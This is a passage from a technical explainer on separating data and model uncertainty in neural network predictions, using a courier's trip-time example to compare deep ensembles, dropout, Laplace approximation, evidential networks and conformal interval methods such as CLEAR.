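2. Train several networks of this design on the same data, each from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order.
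3. For a new input, run all the networks and average their means to get the prediction.
4. Average their noise variances to get the data uncertainty, and take the variance of their means as the model uncertainty.

Suppose the courier adds departure time as a second input and trains five networks. For trips that leave at four in the afternoon, they give these results:

| Distance | Predicted means (minutes) | Average noise variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
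|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 31, 32, 33, 32, 32 | 40 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| 30 km | 70, 82, 95, 76, 87 | 100 | 74.8 | 174.8 |

The noise variances are lower than those of the earlier networks (86 and 400), which used only distance, because departure time explains some of the delays. At 30 km, the means average 82 minutes and differ from that average by −12, 0, 13, −6 and 5 minutes. The squares of these differences average 74.8, so model uncertainty makes up 43% of the total variance, compared with 1% at 10 km.

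These figures are rough, mainly because five predictions are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the networks' means are normally distributed, a 90% confidence interval for the variance across an unlimited number of networks at 30 km runs from about 40 to 530. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, as Valdenegro-Toro does when the networks output only means, has a smaller effect and would give 0.5 and 93.5 here.

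An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation, memory and storage of one. This hardly matters for a small network with two inputs but can be prohibitive for a large model. Gillis and Trappenberg say that five is the common choice and that gains diminish beyond it. In their survey, they treat deep ensembles as the strongest baseline because several independent benchmarks found them better than approximate Bayesian methods in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

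The usual explanation for this success, from Fort and colleagues in 2020, is that networks with different starting weights reach different solutions. These fit the training data about equally well, but changing one gradually into another means passing through weights that fit badly. Versions that need less computation tend to lose this variety. Snapshot ensembles save several copies of one network during a single training run, and the copies usually stay close to the same solution. BatchEnsemble gives its members a shared set of weights with small individual adjustments, and a 2026 study cited in the survey found that the members behave almost identically. Their disagreement is low because they share weights, regardless of how informative the training data are.

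### What ensemble disagreement measures

The courier's five networks were trained on the same trips, so their predictions can differ only because of the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Researchers disagree about whether these differences represent model uncertainty.

Suppose a simple model predicts a trip's time from two numbers, the kilometres up to 20 and the kilometres beyond 20, each multiplied by a weight. The second number is zero for every recorded trip, so its weight keeps its random starting value during training. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.865 minutes per kilometre, predictions at 30 km have a standard deviation of 8.65 minutes, or a variance of 74.8. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting values would raise the variance to 299, although the trips are the same.

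Young proves this for linear models with more weights than training examples, trained on noiseless data until they fit it exactly. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is

α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and P x is the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. For the 30 km trip, that part is the 10 km beyond 20. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the typical error was 1.9%. A Bayesian who believed beforehand that the weights vary with standard deviation τ would calculate τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which depends on a training setting. But the factor is the same for every input, so in this case the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly.

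Young also showed that when networks are trained on a very large number of simulated datasets, their disagreement can fall to zero even though model uncertainty remains. For example, the courier could simulate thousands of cities, half of them with a motorway beyond 20 km, and train each network to predict 30 km times from a city's short trips. The short trips carry no information about the motorway, so the best prediction is always the same even mixture of the two cases, and every well-trained network learns it. Young tested this on the noisy version of the coin-flip example, where the true model uncertainty is 0.368 nats (0.53 bits). The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats. Each network still predicted 50:50, so the total uncertainty was right, but the entropy formula assigned almost all of it to data uncertainty.

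Ordinary ensembles lie between these two cases, as Young acknowledges. One trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear example.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) defends ensembles by comparing them with the bootstrap, which retrains a model on many randomly reweighted copies of its data. Jain and Bates prove that the disagreement among bootstrapped models approaches the mutual information as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that enough data would determine its weights.

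The proof also shows that, with two classes and plenty of data, the mutual information in nats is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The five probabilities from the earlier example, 0.16 to 0.84, have a variance of 0.061. If p is 0.5, this gives 0.175 bits, compared with the exact figure of 0.19.

Jain and Bates then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random training. A deep ensemble captures only the random-training part. They measured both on four classification tasks, with ensembles of 25 networks, or 10 for ImageNet. The last two columns give each estimate as a multiple of the random-training part.

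| Task | Training examples | Data part | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The random-training part was larger than the data part on every task, and the ensemble ranked the test examples in nearly the same order as the random-training part did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the model uncertainty. The table supports this less well when data are scarce. The ensemble estimate was about 88% of the bootstrap estimate for the two parts combined on CIFAR-10, but only about half on the skin lesions. The skin lesion task also used features from a network trained on other images, so the small dataset may not be the only reason for the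 lower share.

Both papers attribute the disagreement to random training. Their results don't conflict, because the proof by Jain and Bates assumes that enough data would determine the answer, which isn't true in Young's examples. The bootstrap fails there as well, because reweighting short trips still gives only short trips. For the courier, the 0.4 at 10 km is a reasonable estimate. The 74.8 at 30 km shows that the trips don't determine the prediction, but its size depends partly on the starting weights. Jain and Bates also suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would, but that can't apply to the motorway.

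### Bayesian approximations: dropout and Laplace

In Bayesian statistics, model uncertainty is a probability distribution over the weights. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any data, and updates it to a posterior, which also takes the data into account. The prediction is an average over all possible weights, with each set counted according to its posterior probability:

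p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

where D is the training data and w the weights. No one can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw sets of weights from close to the true posterior, but they are very slow. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the cheap approximations often differ substantially from the slow ones. One reason is that many of them explore only the neighbourhood of one solution. A network that extends the straight line past 20 km and one that bends there may have very different weights, so an approximation built around the first can miss the second.

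Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Users normally turn it off for predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on approximates Bayesian inference. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different values zeroed each time, and takes the variance of the predictions as model uncertainty. This requires no extra training. Kendall and Gal used this method for their measurements on photographs.

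The main fault of Monte Carlo dropout is that the dropout rate strongly affects the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a network uses dropout only in its last layer, which adds up several contributions. If the network sets a share p of these to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the prediction is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions.

| Distance | Prediction | Variance with 10% dropout | Variance with 50% dropout |
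|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 32 minutes | 1.1 | 10.2 |
| 30 km | 82 minutes | 7.5 | 67.2 |

Changing the dropout rate multiplies the estimate by nine, even with the same weights. The variance is higher at 30 km only because the prediction is larger, and it would be just as high if the courier had recorded thousands of 30 km trips with the same average. Real networks are more complicated, but Gillis and Trappenberg list the same faults. The dropout rate controls both the regularization and the size of the uncertainty, the thinned networks are highly correlated, and the method tends to underestimate model uncertainty far from the training data.

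The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights and measures how quickly the loss rises as they change. If a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse, the data determine that weight closely. If the loss hardly moves, the weight is uncertain. The method has three steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with a loss that corresponds to a probability.
2. Compute the second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the weights, and invert that matrix to get the variances and covariances of the weights.
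3. For a new input, work out how much the prediction changes when each weight changes, and combine this with the variances to get the variance of the prediction.

Suppose a model has one weight, which multiplies the distance by 3.2 minutes per kilometre, and the courier has 100 trips of 10 km with a noise variance of 40. The second derivative of the loss is the sum of the squared distances divided by the noise variance, 10,000/40 = 250, so the variance of the weight is 1/250 = 0.004. The variance of the prediction is the squared distance times 0.004, which is 0.4 at 10 km and 3.6 at 30 km. This matches the ensemble at 10 km but is about a twentieth of the ensemble's 74.8 at 30 km, because the method includes only slightly steeper and slightly flatter lines, and no curves.

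The table of second derivatives for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the table or use only the last layer. A last-layer version works on a trained network without retraining. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that even a last-layer version reduces overconfidence, but it treats the earlier layers' features as certain.

### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

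A network's features are the numbers that its earlier layers pass to the output layer. Feature collapse happens when the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Training a network to tell cats from dogs rewards only features that separate the two, so the network may ignore a camel's hump and give the camel much the same features as a dog. The courier's network could learn a feature that stops rising at 20 km, so a 30 km trip would look like a 20 km one. Any method that uses only the features would then treat the unfamiliar input as familiar. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes feature collapse as a challenge for methods that estimate uncertainty from a single run of one network.

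*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reduces feature collapse with two constraints. The features must change when the input changes, but not too abruptly. Residual connections help with the first constraint by adding each layer's input to its output. Spectral normalization helps with the second by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

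Together, the two constraints limit how far a layer can move inputs apart or together. If the part of the layer that training adjusts can stretch distances by at most a factor c, two inputs that are d apart come out between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, trips of 20 and 30 km come out between 5 and 15 units apart after one layer. After ten such layers the lower limit is about 0.01, and with c = 1 it is zero after the first layer. The constraints therefore discourage collapse in deep networks but don't rule it out.

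Features that preserve distance are useful only if the output layer responds to distance. A Gaussian process does, because it treats outcomes at nearby inputs as strongly correlated and outcomes at distant inputs as nearly independent. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the model lets the average trip time vary with variance s² around a rough guess. After n trips at one distance with noise variance σ², the model uncertainty d kilometres away is

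s² − s⁴ k² / (s² + σ²/n), with k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades. Take s² = 400, σ² = 40, ℓ = 5 km and 100 trips at 20 km. The model uncertainty is 0.4 at 20 km, 253 at 25 km and 393 at 30 km, and it approaches 400 further out. An address far from the data therefore always gets a large value. The value still depends on settings, since a length scale of 20 km would give only 89 at 30 km.

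The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), published in 2022, combines these parts by applying spectral normalization to the earlier layers and replacing the output layer with a fast approximation to a Gaussian process on the features. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it matches a deep ensemble on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than a single network. However, it doesn't represent the differences between separate solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a 2022 study which found that single-network methods are sensitive to architecture and training.

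Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a related method for classification, leaves the output layer unchanged. It trains a network with spectral normalization, fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class, and treats an input as uncertain if its features lie where all the curves are low. The courier's network has only distance and departure time as inputs, so the courier could get similar information by counting the recorded trips with a similar distance and departure time.

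### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed a different check on the features in 2019. After training a network, they train a set of small functions, called certificates, to output zero for the features of every training example. An input whose features give values far from zero is probably unfamiliar. The certificates form the columns of a matrix C, and training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Cᵀφ(xᵢ), 0) + λ ‖CᵀC − I‖

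where φ(xᵢ) are the features of training example i, ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, certificates that output zero for everything would be perfect and useless. The penalty makes them differ from one another and keeps them from shrinking to zero. The uncertainty score of a new input is ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖², the sum of the squared certificate outputs. The user flags inputs whose score exceeds a high percentile of the scores on familiar data.

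Suppose the courier's network has two features, both equal to the distance on every training trip. The certificate (first feature − second feature)/√2 is then always zero in training. If the second feature stops rising at 20 km, a 30 km trip has features 30 and 20, and its score, the squared certificate, is 10²/2 = 50. If both features stop at 20, or if both continue to 30, the score is zero. Certificates can detect an unusual input only if it changes a combination of features that hardly varied in training, and a 30 km trip may not do so. The accompanying theorem has the same condition. It shows that certificates can separate two groups of inputs if the directions in which their features barely vary are sufficiently different.

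Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested the method on four image datasets with ten classes each. They trained networks on five of the classes and measured how well each method distinguished images of the other five from images of the trained ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image from an untrained class gets a higher uncertainty score than a random image from a trained class. Guessing gives 0.5.

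| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Certificates without the penalty | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Classifier trained on both groups | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

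Softmax entropy is the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output probabilities, so it requires no extra training and almost no extra computation. Certificates scored three points higher on average but lower on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Dropout did as well as certificates on average, though it required training a new network. The comparison tested only detection, included no deep ensemble, and is now mostly of historical interest. The courier couldn't add a score of 50 to the noise variance, because the score isn't a variance in minutes.

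### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs both a prediction and its model uncertainty in a single run. For classification, it outputs a distribution over the class probabilities, like the prior networks of Malinin and Gales. For regression, a widely used version from 2020 outputs four values, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the data uncertainty is β/(α − 1) and the model uncertainty is β/((α − 1)ν). The value ν acts like a number of past observations. If the courier's network outputs γ = 32, ν = 100, α = 3 and β = 80 at 10 km, the data uncertainty is 40 and the model uncertainty is 0.4, as if the prediction were based on 100 earlier trips. At 30 km, γ = 82, ν = 1.34, α = 3 and β = 200 would give a data uncertainty of about 100 and a model uncertainty of about 75.

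The main objection is that training does not reward the network for outputting the right ν. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) makes the argument with coin tosses. A coin has a single true probability of heads, and the data are only tosses, so they can't be used to check a spread of probabilities. Some evidential losses average the error over the network's predicted distribution of probabilities. If that distribution has mean 0.5 and variance v, the average squared error is 0.25 + v whether the coin lands heads or tails. The loss is smallest when v is zero, so it favours complete certainty about the probability even after a single toss.

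To prevent this, evidential methods add a penalty, of strength λ, that favours spread-out distributions. Bengs and colleagues prove that the estimated uncertainty still falls to zero if λ is too small, and that it never does, even with unlimited data, if λ is too large. They also simulated a fair coin, and the table gives the uncertainty after training as an entropy, from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance).

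| Penalty λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Except with the smallest penalty, uncertainty falls as the number of tosses grows, but λ determines how much each toss counts. Multiplying both the penalty and the number of tosses by ten gives almost the same result, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. Evidential networks usually apply it to every training example, and then uncertainty does not fall with more data either. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives what an ideally trained network would output under several popular classification losses. The total evidence, which plays the role of ν,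 is 1/λ for every familiar input. With λ = 0.01, the network would behave as if it had been trained on 100 relevant examples, whether the actual number was ten thousand or ten million.

Other evidential losses, including the usual ones for regression, first average over the network's distribution and then compare the resulting prediction with the outcome. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that different outputs can then give identical predictions. In the courier's case, the predicted distribution depends only on γ, α and β(1 + 1/ν), so replacing ν = 100 and β = 80 with ν = 1 and β = 40.4 leaves it unchanged. The total variance stays at 40.4, but the data variance falls from 40 to 20.2 and the model variance rises from 0.4 to 20.2. No number of 10 km trips could show which split is right,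 so the split depends on the penalty.

Jürgens and colleagues also compared evidential networks with a reference, the spread of predictions from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh sample of generated data with a known pattern. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from the reference, particularly in the region without training data, and changing λ over several orders of magnitude didn't close the gap. When they trained 40 evidential networks on the same 1,000 examples without a penalty, using the loss that averages first, the outputs varied widely from run to run. They describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget that fixes the total uncertainty the network distributes over the training examples.

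Evidential networks nevertheless do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, and they suspect that the scores reflect how common an input's features are in the training data. Shen and colleagues also regard these networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. As a remedy, they train several models on resampled data and then train one evidential network to reproduce the models' spread, which brings back much of the training computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a separate fault, in which a network that assigns zero evidence to a training example gets a zero gradient and can't learn from that example.

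Defenders of the approach have mostly narrowed their claims. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, show that evidential training is a form of Bayesian updating in which the evidence replaces real counts. They say that its output represents distributional uncertainty, the third type that Malinin and Gales proposed, and accept that this uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports qualitative evidence against the strongest form of the criticism: the model uncertainty of its evidential-style classifier fell as the CIFAR-10 training set grew. It recommends the scores for relative comparisons. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, treats the method as a heuristic and uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the estimated uncertainty from falling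 to zero.

The courier could therefore use an evidential network to rank addresses by how unfamiliar they are, but not to get a variance measured in minutes. An ensemble's variance at 30 km also has an arbitrary scale. But at 10 km, disagreement among separately trained networks reflects how closely the trips determine the prediction, and five small networks cost the firm little to train.

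## Putting both uncertainties into one interval

For the address 30 km away, the courier has a quantile network's interval of 70 to 102 minutes and a deep ensemble whose predicted means range from 70 to 95 minutes. The customer needs a single interval, and neither result is enough alone. The quantile network's interval follows the spread of recorded times, and no recorded trip was longer than 20 km. The ensemble's disagreement leaves out the variation caused by traffic jams and locked gates.

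An interval that ignores model uncertainty can even be narrower for unusual inputs than for typical ones. In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) measured this on 12 datasets using conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which moves both ends of every interval by the same amount. On six of them, the average interval was narrower for outliers (inputs unlike most of the others) than for ordinary inputs. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, it was 17% narrower.

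### Several quantile networks

The simplest remedy is to train several quantile networks, as for a deep ensemble, and average their lower ends and their upper ends. The spread of the ends then serves as model uncertainty. For trips that leave at four in the afternoon, five such networks might output these 90% intervals:

| Network | 10 km (minutes) | 30 km (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 41 | 58 to 84 |
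| 2 | 26 to 42 | 70 to 104 |
| 3 | 26 to 43 | 83 to 123 |
| 4 | 26 to 42 | 64 to 92 |
| 5 | 27 to 42 | 75 to 107 |
| Average | 26 to 42 | 70 to 102 |
| Standard deviation of the two ends | 0.63 and 0.63 | 8.6 and 13.4 |

The average interval at 30 km is still only 32 minutes wide, so averaging doesn't put the disagreement into the interval.

Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, prefer this kind of ensemble to one whose networks output means and variances, because the pinball loss doesn't assume a bell curve and makes training more stable. They tested it on two artificial problems. In the first, the networks learned two wavy functions of two inputs. Two regions had no training data and two others had random noise, but the estimated model uncertainty was high in all four. In the second, the networks predicted the position of a robot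 arm's tip from the position of its base and the angles of its four joints. The training data had no noise but left out a range of angles for one joint, and the estimated data uncertainty still rose in that range.

Both errors come from thin data. Each network trains on a subsample, and if that is small, each one fits the noise differently, which looks like model uncertainty. Where there are no data at all, the ends of an interval are arbitrary. Ansari and co-authors therefore gather more data wherever either kind of uncertainty is high, retrain, and repeat. Uncertainty that disappears was model uncertainty, and the rest is noise. In the first problem, only the noisy regions were still uncertain after two rounds, and the robot arm's uncertainty vanished after four. The courier would have to send drivers 30 km to collect the extra data. Ansari and co-authors present their results as maps and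 don't report coverage, so the results are weak evidence of the intervals' quality.

Taking the outermost ends instead of the averages puts the disagreement directly into the interval. At 30 km, the lowest lower end is 58 minutes and the highest upper end is 123. *CREDO* calls this range an envelope. It builds the envelope from many networks drawn from an approximate Bayesian posterior, after discarding a small share of the most extreme ends, and then corrects it on calibration data just as CQR does. The envelope is already about a minute wider at each end than the average interval at familiar distances, so suppose the correction falls from 3 minutes to 2. The width of the final interval then has three parts:

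| Distance | Average width of the networks' intervals | Extra width of the envelope | Correction at both ends | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 16 | 2 | 4 | 23 to 45 |
| 30 km | 32 | 33 | 4 | 56 to 125 |

The first part represents data uncertainty and the second represents model uncertainty. The envelope contains every network's own interval, so if any one of the five networks has the right quantiles, the envelope contains at least 90% of outcomes. A refined version discards fewer extremes where the nearest training examples are far away, but it can only preserve disagreement that already exists between the networks.

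The refined version had the best interval score, or tied for it, on nine of the 12 datasets. On a power-plant dataset, its score was 15% worse than CQR's. On nine datasets, it lengthened the intervals for outliers, relative to those for ordinary inputs, more than CQR did. On the concrete samples, the intervals for outliers were 15% longer than those for ordinary inputs instead of 17% shorter.

If a model trains in seconds, resampling can replace the quantile networks. The courier could train 50 ordinary models on random resamples of its trips. For each recorded trip, it computes the out-of-bag error, which is the error of the models that didn't train on that trip. It then uses the same models to predict the time for the new address, and calculates a lower value by subtracting the error and an upper value by adding it. The interval runs from a low percentile of the lower values to a high percentile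 of the upper values. Large out-of-bag errors and disagreement between the models both widen it. MAPIE's *Estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, a worked example for a software library, compares this method with CQR on 300 points that become sparse towards both edges.

### Scaling the correction by model uncertainty

Another approach keeps a single quantile interval but makes the correction larger where model uncertainty is high. CQR-r, an older variant of CQR, doesn't reliably do this. It makes the correction proportional to the interval's width, which measures noise, and noise can be low where model uncertainty is high. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, give the example of a patient group that is rare in a medical study but has outcomes that vary little. CQR-r would widen this group's intervals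 least, although the study has little information about the group.

They use the spread of the quantile estimates instead. Let g_lo(x) and g_hi(x) be the standard deviations of the lower and upper ends across several networks. The interval is

[lower end − t × g_lo(x), upper end + t × g_hi(x)]

For each calibration trip, the courier measures how far the actual time falls outside each end of the interval (negative if it falls inside), divides that by the spread of that end, and keeps the larger result as the score. It sets t to the score at CQR's usual rank, so the guarantee of 90% average coverage still holds. If t is 4.75, the correction at 10 km is 4.75 × 0.63 = 3 minutes, the same as with plain CQR. At 30 km the corrections are 41 and 64 minutes, and the interval runs from 29 to 166 minutes.

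That interval is probably too wide. At 10 km the five networks nearly agree, but their intervals are all too narrow, perhaps because they all overfit. Correcting this shared error takes a large t, which also multiplies the large spread at 30 km. A negative t, which occurs when the raw intervals contain too many calibration trips, would be worse because it narrows the intervals most where the networks disagree most. With t = −1, the interval at 30 km would run from 79 to 89 minutes.

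Rossellini and colleagues simulated 100 examples in which the noise was greatest where data were plentiful and the curve changed fastest where data were rare. Over 150 repetitions, CQR covered too few outcomes in the sparse region and too many elsewhere, while the scaled version's coverage stayed near 90% throughout. The researchers chose settings that made the network overfit, so the correction was large. On nine real datasets, the scaled version improved the interval score over CQR by at most 1.5%. Those tests used forests of decision trees, which often come close to 90% coverage without any correction, so the correction to be scaled was small.

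A second version sorts the interval ends from all the networks and uses the calibration set to decide how far out in the sorted lists to go. With five networks, the choices at 30 km include 64 to 107 and 58 to 123. If the outermost ends cover too few calibration trips, the interval is infinite, which Azizi and colleagues saw on one dataset. In tests by Rossellini and co-authors, this version improved on CQR's interval score by 1% to 9% on seven of nine datasets. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) later compared seven methods using boosted trees, and this version had the worst score on 12 of 13 datasets. The choice of ensemble therefore seems to matter a great deal.

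The 2025 paper's own method, EPICSCORE, learns how large the correction should be at each input:

1. Divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. Compute the CQR scores on the first part, and train a Bayesian model to predict the distribution of the score from the inputs.
3. Convert each score in the second part into its percentile under the predicted distribution, and take the percentile at CQR's usual rank.
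4. For a new input, find the score at that percentile of its predicted distribution, and move both ends of the interval by that amount.

Suppose step 3 gives the 92nd percentile. If the model predicts that 92% of scores are below 3 minutes at 10 km and below 25 minutes at 30 km, the intervals are 23 to 45 minutes at 10 km and 45 to 127 minutes at 30 km. On the 13 datasets, the interval score of the best EPICSCORE version ranged from 1% worse than CQR's to 24% better. In the *CREDO* tests, the advantage was at most about 5%. The method also corrects the quantile model's errors in estimating noise, so some of the gain may not come from accounting for model uncertainty.

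The interval at 30 km depends on which Bayesian model the courier picks. One based on decision trees predicts the same value everywhere beyond the last recorded trip, so its correction stops growing there. A Gaussian process assigns high uncertainty to inputs far from the data. It can also model the quantiles directly, which gives g_lo and g_hi without an ensemble. The usual Laplace approximation fails here because the pinball loss is made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (Nava and Sigrist, 2026) instead uses the curvature of the expected loss, which at the quantile equals the density of outcomes.

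### CLEAR: a separate weight for each kind of uncertainty

Scaling the correction leaves the raw interval unchanged, even if the quantile network misjudges the noise everywhere. CLEAR, the method of Azizi and co-authors, gives each kind of uncertainty its own weight:

lower end = f(x) − γ₁ a_lo(x) − γ₂ e_lo(x)

upper end = f(x) + γ₁ a_hi(x) + γ₂ e_hi(x)

Here f(x) is the point prediction. The data arms, a_lo and a_hi, are the distances that noise adds below and above it, and the model arms, e_lo and e_hi, are the distances that model uncertainty adds. The weights are γ₁ and γ₂. For 90% intervals, the procedure is:

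1. Train an ensemble on resamples of the training set. Use the median of its predictions as f(x), and the distances from the median to the ensemble's 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles as the model arms.
2. Subtract the predictions from the recorded outcomes, and train quantile models on these errors. The data arms are the distances from the median error to the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles.
3. List candidate values for the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁.
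4. For each ratio, find the smallest γ₁ at which the intervals contain the required number of held-out examples. This is the same number as in CQR.
5. Keep the ratio whose interval ends have the lowest pinball loss on held-out data.

Five networks are too few to estimate a 0.05 quantile directly, so the courier can treat their means as normally distributed and multiply the standard deviation of those means by 1.645. This gives arms for model uncertainty of about 1 minute at 10 km and 14 minutes at 30 km. Suppose the weights are 1.1 for data uncertainty and 2 for model uncertainty.

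| Distance | Prediction | Data arms | Model arm | CQR interval | CLEAR interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 32 | 6 and 10 | 1 | 23 to 45 | 23.4 to 45.0 |
| 30 km | 82 | 12 and 20 | 14 | 67 to 105 | 40.8 to 132.0 |

The upper end at 30 km, for example, is 82 + 1.1 × 20 + 2 × 14 = 132.

The 1.1 comes from the calibration trips. One 10 km trip took 45 minutes, 13 more than predicted. The ratio λ is 2/1.1 = 1.82, so the combined upper arm is 10 + 1.82 × 1 = 11.82 minutes. The trip falls just inside the interval when γ₁ = 13/11.82 = 1.1. The courier computes this value for every calibration trip, sorts the values and uses the one at CQR's rank as γ₁.

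The two methods almost agree at 10 km, where model uncertainty contributes 4 of CLEAR's 21.6 minutes. At 30 km, model uncertainty contributes 56 of CLEAR's 91.2 minutes. CLEAR's wider interval includes the earlier network's prediction of 112 minutes, which was outside the CQR interval.

### Tests of CLEAR

Azizi and co-authors ran CLEAR on 17 public datasets, with 95% intervals and ten random splits per dataset. In one set of experiments, the model uncertainty came from a deep ensemble and the data uncertainty from Simultaneous Quantile Regression. With every method adjusted to the same coverage on the test data, CLEAR's intervals were on average 28.6% narrower than the deep ensemble's and 13.4% narrower than those of Simultaneous Quantile Regression. Its pinball loss was 24.0% and 13.7% lower, respectively. The width reductions changed by no more than a percentage point when the team first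 calibrated the two comparison methods on held-out data.

Beating methods that each specialise in one kind of uncertainty is a fairly easy test. The main experiments, which mostly used tree-based models, help to show where the gain came from. Intervals from an ensemble's spread alone were 17.4% wider than CLEAR's, and intervals from quantile models trained on the outcomes were 28.2% wider. When the quantile models were trained on errors, as in step 2, their intervals were only 3% wider. Most of the gain in width over quantile regression therefore came from training on errors rather than from adding model uncertainty. Azizi and co-authors explain that an underfitted quantile model of the outcomes can be badly wrong, while an underfitted model of the errors at worst assumes the same noise everywhere.

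Average width is a poor measure of the benefit at sparse inputs, because few test examples lie there. A simulation with one input and noise of constant size gives better evidence. Quantile models trained on errors had good coverage where data were dense but too little at the edges. CLEAR kept the target coverage of 90% throughout, averaged over 100 simulated datasets.

CLEAR also beat both versions of the method by Rossellini and co-authors on 14 of the 17 datasets. On three of them it was two to three times better on several measures. Much of the difference came from the underlying models, and the gap narrowed substantially when both approaches used the same ones. In that comparison, fixing the weight on data uncertainty at 1 was never more than 10% better than CLEAR on any dataset or measure.

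Azizi and co-authors predicted house prices in Ames, Iowa, first from about 80 features and then from only the two most useful ones. They also varied the data cleaning across the ensemble, since choices such as how to fill in missing values affect the prediction too. The intervals had a target coverage of 90%.

| Features | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Ensemble spread | 87% | $107,880 |
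| Two | CQR | 89% | $104,741 |
| Two | CLEAR | 89% | $98,571 |
| All | Ensemble spread | 89% | $57,594 |
| All | CQR | 87% | $62,398 |
| All | CLEAR | 89% | $56,745 |

CQR did better than the ensemble with two features, but the ensemble did better with all features. CLEAR had the narrowest intervals in both cases, though with all features it improved on the ensemble by only 1.5%. Its ratio of model to data uncertainty rose from 0.03 with two features to 7.72 with all features. Adding departure time to the courier's network had an effect in the same direction.

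The size of the rise is less reliable. The fitted λ went from 0.6 to 14.5, so the ratio before weighting rose only from about 0.05 to 0.53. A large λ can mean that model uncertainty matters more, but it can also compensate for a poor estimate of the noise. For example, the published algorithm measures errors on the training set, which can make the data arms too short, and a larger λ could offset this.

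### Limits of the fitted weights

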